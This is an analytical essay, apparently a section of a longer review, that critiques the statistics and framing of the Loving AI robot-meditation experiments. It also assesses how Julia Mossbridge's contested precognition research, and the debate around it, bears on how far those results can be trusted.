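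The team also used the network to predict changes in love, based on how much detected happiness and sadness changed as participants opened their eyes after their second meditation. Together, these two measures accounted for 31 percent of the variation in how much love scores changed (p < 0.003). Surprisingly, love rose more in people whose faces shifted towards sadness and away from happiness. These people may have been deeply moved, or they may have been calm and the network mislabelled them. The hypothesis was only that changes in detected emotions would predict changes in feelings, so the opposite pattern would have confirmed it equally well.

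In another analysis, Mossbridge and colleagues tested whether people's mood improved more when the robot's or avatar's expressions matched their own. They used seven predictors, one for each emotion, with only about two dozen people. Seven columns of random numbers would account for around 30 percent of the variation in a group that small. The actual predictors accounted for 68 percent, which is probably more than luck (p < 0.008), but the result needs repeating with new participants before anyone uses it to design robots.

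The team corrected for having made four attempts at prediction, and both of these results remained significant. The team reports no correction for its other tests. The table above contains 14 of them, and if none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. The strongest results, such as the rise in love in experiment 1, are unlikely to be false positives. The robot group's result for unconditional love could well be one, because it only just reached significance.

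### Later descriptions of the results

The workshop paper's title claims that interactions with the android "Improve Social Welfare", but the researchers measured nothing about society and did not follow participants beyond the session. The text is more careful, mostly describing the conversations as "correlated with" loving feelings.

Later accounts leave out much of this caution. Griggs calls the results "powerful" and writes that "objective measures confirmed these changes", mentioning the fall in anger and disgust but not the rise in sadness. Hanson Robotics also omits the rise in sadness and reports that participants had "higher levels of happiness", although the change in pleasant mood was not significant in experiment 2, which used the neural network. The company adds that people rated conversations higher when the robot matched their happy or surprised expressions, but in the workshop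 paper only surprise and fear were significant predictors.

In *Making Friends with Robots*, Marilyn Schlitz (2019), a dean at Sofia University, where experiment 2 took place, calls the experiment a "controlled study". That is only partly right, because it compared three versions of the machine but had no group without one. Schlitz also describes a half-hour chat with Sophia about nature, religion and robot rights, in which she felt "palpable" connection and empathy. She was already well disposed towards the robot, but her account suggests that some people can feel close to it without guided meditation.

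No other laboratory seems to have repeated the Loving AI experiments, and nobody seems to have published a critique devoted to them. The lack of criticism is little evidence that the experiments are sound, because a short workshop paper with 61 participants can easily go unexamined.

### What a stronger trial looks like

Recent trials of supportive chatbots have features that the Loving AI studies lacked. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. They registered the trial in advance and directly tested whether the groups changed by different amounts. Anxiety fell a little among the chatbot users and rose in the other two groups, leaving a gap of about 2 points on a 21-point scale.

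Post-traumatic stress symptoms fell by 0.20 standard deviations in the chatbot group, as much as anxiety did. But they also fell among the students on the waiting list, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). Without that comparison, the drops in both anxiety and post-traumatic stress would have looked like benefits of the chatbot.

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can't show which part of the treatment helps, or whether people improve because they expect to. That requires a comparison with something similar. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, gave 147 adults a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. On one of two depression questionnaires, both chatbot groups improved significantly more than the untreated group, and by nearly the same amount. The therapy chatbot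 did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, so its design may have added little, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

For Loving AI, a similar trial would randomly assign people to the robot's guided session, the same session led by a human teacher or a recording, or an ordinary chat with the robot. Mossbridge's team probably couldn't have afforded this, since she described its seed funding as "tiny". But the workshop paper ends by recommending the technology for "scalable treatments for everyday mental health concerns", and that recommendation needs evidence from such a trial.

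## Mossbridge's parapsychology research and its bearing on the project

Readers who can't see how a team made its choices have to rely partly on its judgement. Some would trust Mossbridge's judgement less because she also studies precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Predictive anticipatory activity*, Mossbridge defines it as thought, perception, behaviour or a bodily change that reliably predicts events nobody could have caused or inferred. Most scientists think no such ability exists. The objection is a general one, and nobody appears to have published it against Loving AI itself.

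### The ties between Loving AI and parapsychology

During the pilot, Mossbridge was a fellow of IONS, directed its Innovation Lab and held a visiting post at Northwestern University. Monroe also listed IONS as an affiliation, so two of the five authors on the project's first report belonged to it. IONS studies meditation, but it also studies claims that most scientists reject. Its website has sections on psychic research, "subtle energy" healing and channeling (receiving messages from supposed non-physical sources). *Recent Research on Precognitive Lucid Dreaming* (Aroa, 2026), published on that site, describes one of Mossbridge's latest experiments.

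The workshop paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues lists as funders the Hummingbird Foundation, which paid through IONS, and apparently also Hanson Robotics, the OpenCog Foundation and SingularityNET. A company that hires out Sophia has a more obvious interest in good results than a parapsychology institute does.

The second experiment took place in the Transpersonal Psychology Laboratory at Sofia University. Schlitz, the university's dean of transpersonal psychology, the study of spiritual and self-transcendent experience, welcomed the robot there. She and Dean Radin, a parapsychologist at IONS, had earlier co-written a study of a year-long community practice programme. Goertzel and colleagues cited it as evidence that self-transcendence improves health, so part of the project's scientific background came from the same circle of researchers. However, the study was about well-being rather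 than psychic abilities.

Goertzel also has a link to parapsychology. He co-edited *Evidence for Psi* (2014), a collection of thirteen research reports on psychic phenomena, according to the article *Julia Mossbridge* in the Society for Psychical Research's online Psi Encyclopedia.

### Bodies that seem to react too early

Mossbridge's most prominent work on precognition is *Predictive Physiological Anticipation Preceding Seemingly Unpredictable Stimuli* (Mossbridge, Tressoldi and Utts, 2012), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 26 studies from seven laboratories, dating from 1978 to 2010. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at pictures that a computer picks at random, some violent or erotic and some neutral, while sensors record sweating, heart rate, pupil size or brain activity. In other experiments, people guess which of four cards the computer will choose and then learn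 whether they were right.

People's bodies react differently after a shocking picture than after a calm one. The meta-analysis tested whether the readings already differed in the same direction during the seconds before the picture appeared. For almost every study, the effect size was

effect size = t / √n

where t is the test statistic for the difference in readings before the two kinds of event, and n is the number of participants. The overall figure was 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.29. The average difference was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, and chance alone would very rarely produce it across so many studies (p < 0.0000001). An effect that small is hard to see in any one experiment. With 35 participants, a typical number for these studies, a researcher would get a significant result only about one time in four.

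The three researchers started with 49 studies. They dropped most of the other 23 because they couldn't tell how participants' bodies had reacted after the event, and many of those studies had also found differences. But they also had to leave out a brain-scanning study that found no effect, because its authors had not published the necessary statistics. A correction for missing studies lowered the effect size to between 0.17 and 0.18. The better-designed half of the studies had a slightly larger average effect than the rest (0.24 against 0.19), whereas one would expect a smaller effect if sloppy work explained the result.

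A more ordinary explanation is expectation. After several calm pictures in a row, people tend to feel that a shocking one is due (the gambler's fallacy), and their arousal rises. This can imitate precognition even when the computer chooses fairly. Take an invented session with only two pictures, in which arousal starts at 0, rises to 1 after a calm picture and drops back to 0 after a shocking one:

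- Calm, then shocking: arousal is 0 before the calm picture and 1 before the shocking one, a difference of 1.
- Shocking, then calm: arousal is 0 before both, a difference of 0.

Sessions with two pictures of the same kind allow no comparison. The two mixed orders are equally likely, so on average arousal is 0.5 higher before shocking pictures, even though nobody has sensed anything in advance. The bias shrinks as sessions get longer, but the effect the meta-analysis found is also small. Researchers in 19 of the 26 studies checked for expectation, usually by testing whether arousal rose with the number of calm pictures in a row, and none concluded that it explained their results.

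### Schwarzkopf's critique and the reply

In *We should have seen this coming* (2014), the neuroscientist Samuel Schwarzkopf argued that those checks were inadequate because they assume arousal rises in a straight line with expectation. Long runs of calm pictures are also rare, which leaves little data for the part of the line that matters most. He proposed telling participants how likely a shocking picture was, to see whether expectation alone produced the same readings.

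He criticized both the meta-analysis and its follow-up, *Predicting the unpredictable* by Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues (2014), which has bolder wording. In 2012 the researchers had preferred the term "unexplained anticipatory activity" because it didn't imply that an effect could come before its cause. Two years later they wrote that the human body "can apparently detect" random events up to ten seconds in the future.

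*We Did See This Coming* (Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2015) responds to six of Schwarzkopf's points and has the stronger argument on some of them. Schwarzkopf had complained that these experiments often use about two calm pictures for every shocking one, so participants could learn the odds. The team replied that participants who learned the odds should expect a calm picture every time, which would work against the effect. He had also asked why the meta-analysis left out the many similar recordings from ordinary emotion research. The team had asked mainstream laboratories for fourteen data sets and received two. Both contained something like the effect, but the team drew no firm conclusion from them because those laboratories' methods of ordering pictures made expectation a bigger problem.

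The reply is weaker on expectation itself. The team simulated experiments and estimated that about 8 percent of the 19 studies could contain a false effect that the checks had missed. But the simulation used the straight-line assumption that Schwarzkopf disputed. The team accepted that the real relationship may not be a straight line, and recommended experiments in which each person sees only one picture. This would solve the problem because no run of pictures could build up.

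Schwarzkopf's broadest objection was that an effect of the future on the past would violate the second law of thermodynamics. It would also undermine much of neuroscience, where researchers routinely treat the moments before an event as a neutral baseline. Mossbridge and her co-authors answered that some microscopic physical processes work the same in both directions of time and that a few synapses might be enough to produce the effect, but they offered no theory of how. A tiny p-value can't settle the matter either, because it is evidence against chance but doesn't rule out a flaw that the studies share.

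### Later reviews and tests

The argument resumed when Mossbridge and Radin reviewed several kinds of evidence in *Precognition as a Form of Prospection* (2018). They wrote that the consequences would be "profound" if independent researchers could repeat the results with preregistered designs, which commit them to their methods and analysis beforehand. Houran, Lange and Hooper replied in *Cross-Examining the Case for Precognition* (2018) that the effects were "neither meaningful, interpretable, nor even convincingly replicable" and that modern physics counts against them.

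In a separate comment, *On the plausibility of scientific hypotheses* (2018), Schwarzkopf argued that scientists should consider how plausible a hypothesis is before testing it. In *The (Really) Astonishing Hypothesis* (2018), Whittmann quoted him as writing that "if the hypothesis is impossible, it must necessarily be false", and called this ideology. In their response, *Plausibility, statistical interpretations, physical mechanisms and a new outlook* (2018), Mossbridge and Radin argued that implausibility is a weak argument against data, and that researchers worried too much about false positives and too little about missing real effects.

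Whittmann has a point, since no experiment could persuade someone who has already ruled out precognition. But a sceptic can doubt precognition without calling it impossible, if they think an unnoticed flaw in a few dozen small studies is more likely.

New pooled results did not resolve this. In *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*, Duggan and Tressoldi (2018) found an effect size of 0.28 across 27 experiments, most of them newer. Without the new studies by Mossbridge and Tressoldi, it was 0.22, with a much wider interval of 0.05 to 0.39. So other researchers were also getting positive results, and the effect persisted in preregistered studies. However, results varied far more between experiments than in the 2012 analysis, which Tressoldi had also co-written.

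The largest recent test concerned a different claim, the psychologist Daryl Bem's 2011 report that students could guess, slightly more often than chance, which of two curtains on a screen would turn out to hide an erotic picture. Walleczek, Stillfried and colleagues repeated the experiment with 26,483 participants in three studies, reported in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol of the transparent psi* (2025). The first study did not reproduce Bem's result and gave weak evidence of the opposite, that people guessed correctly slightly less often than chance. The second confirmed this below-chance result (49.65 percent correct, p = 0.013), but the third did not (50.07 percent). The team judged a false positive the more plausible explanation. The studies show how a tiny effect can pass a strict confirmatory test once and then disappear, but they don't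 refute the 2012 meta-analysis, because they tested conscious guesses rather than bodily reactions.

Mossbridge has continued to work on precognition. In a 2025 study, a man who can tell when he is dreaming tried to dream of pictures that a random number generator would select later. Skilled judges matched three of five dreams to the right pictures. Randomly pairing five dreams with five pictures would produce at least three correct matches about 9 percent of the time. Aroa quotes the researchers' description of the result as "weak but encouraging evidence" and their admission that the judging method made it hard to tell whether three hits beat chance.

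### Whether this counts against Loving AI

Loving AI did not depend on precognition, which weakens the crudest form of the objection, that a project with these ties can't be trusted at all. The workshop paper has seven hypotheses, about love, mood, arousal, heartbeats, facial expressions and eye contact, and all of them could be true even if psychic powers don't exist. Few people would be surprised if guided meditation left volunteers feeling calmer or more affectionate.

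The project's defenders could also point out that Goldie Nejat, a roboticist in the University of Toronto's department of mechanical and industrial engineering, co-wrote the paper. Her involvement is reassuring about who worked on the project, but neither her name nor IONS's is a good reason to accept or reject the results.

The team did not hide these ties, which would look worse if it had. IONS appears on the first page of the 2017 report, and Mossbridge defends precognition in public. In *The Science of Precognition*, a post on IONS's website, Mossbridge quotes Wikipedia's description of the subject as pseudoscience and calls that view "uninformed". Stone's remark that Mossbridge is "the first to admit she's a little woo-woo" is weaker evidence of openness, because the words are Stone's and the reason Stone gives is Mossbridge's belief in unconditional love, not precognition.

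A more reasonable objection is that someone with a record of defending small, contested effects should have to meet a stricter standard of evidence. If precognition isn't real, the studies in the meta-analysis show how far capable researchers can go wrong with small samples, noisy measurements and flexible analysis. Loving AI had all three. Psi Encyclopedia's *Presentiment Research Methods* summarises James Kennedy's warning that decisions about processing bodily data can introduce bias unless researchers fix them in advance. The Loving AI team predicted changes in love from people's faces at a single moment, and doesn't say in its paper that it chose that moment in advance. For the voice-only version, the team hypothesised only that "some of these hypotheses" would hold with eye contact and fail without it, so many different outcomes would have confirmed the prediction.

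One of Mossbridge's own psychic experiments gives a more specific reason for caution. According to Psi Encyclopedia, she and two colleagues gave 35 volunteers two hypnotic suggestions, one to feel unconditional love and the other to use precognition and move things with their minds. Feelings of unconditional love rose, but psychic scores did not. If hypnotic suggestion can raise those feelings without a robot, it is more plausible that subtler hints contributed to the results in Loving AI. The researchers then noticed that volunteers had done well on one precognition task before the hypnosis, especially those who felt more unconditional love. They speculated that an influence running backwards in time might explain this, although most scientists would have suspected a coincidence first.

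Still, it would be unfair to hold Mossbridge to a stricter standard than other psychologists. Schwarzkopf himself warned mainstream researchers against blaming parapsychologists alone, and wrote, "We all must be more critical." Some of Mossbridge's precognition research is stricter than Loving AI was, with preregistered analyses, hardware random number generators and experiments limited to a single event per person. Loving AI also needs the independent, preregistered replication that she and Radin wanted for precognition, and a reader who had never heard of IONS could see that from the design of its experiments. Her record matters mainly where the published paper leaves choices unexplained, because readers have to take those choices on trust.

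Spiritual beliefs may also have influenced how the team interpreted its results. The clearest example is Goertzel's remark that people in the pilot felt in touch with a love that "the universe as a whole feels for them", which no questionnaire could show. But he introduced the remark as a "cosmic" summary, admitted that it "sounds a bit out there", and had just described the pilot as a very small step from a scientific point of view. He kept his personal impression separate from the findings, as scientists with unusual beliefs should.

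The workshop paper's conclusion is a better example because it has no such label. Mossbridge and her co-authors write that the technology can help people reach "states consistent with the peak of human development". Higher scores on questions about love support that conclusion only if one accepts Maslow's hierarchy and treats feeling more loving as a sign of self-transcendence. Those ideas don't come from parapsychology, and many psychologists take them seriously, but the experiments didn't test them.

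The team had planned a safeguard against reading too much into the sessions. In 2017 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that independent coders would judge participants' emotions from the videos, and Goertzel said these coders would be blind to details that could sway them. The workshop paper contains only the neural network's ratings and none from human coders, so the vivid accounts of participants' experiences still come largely from people who hoped the robot would work.
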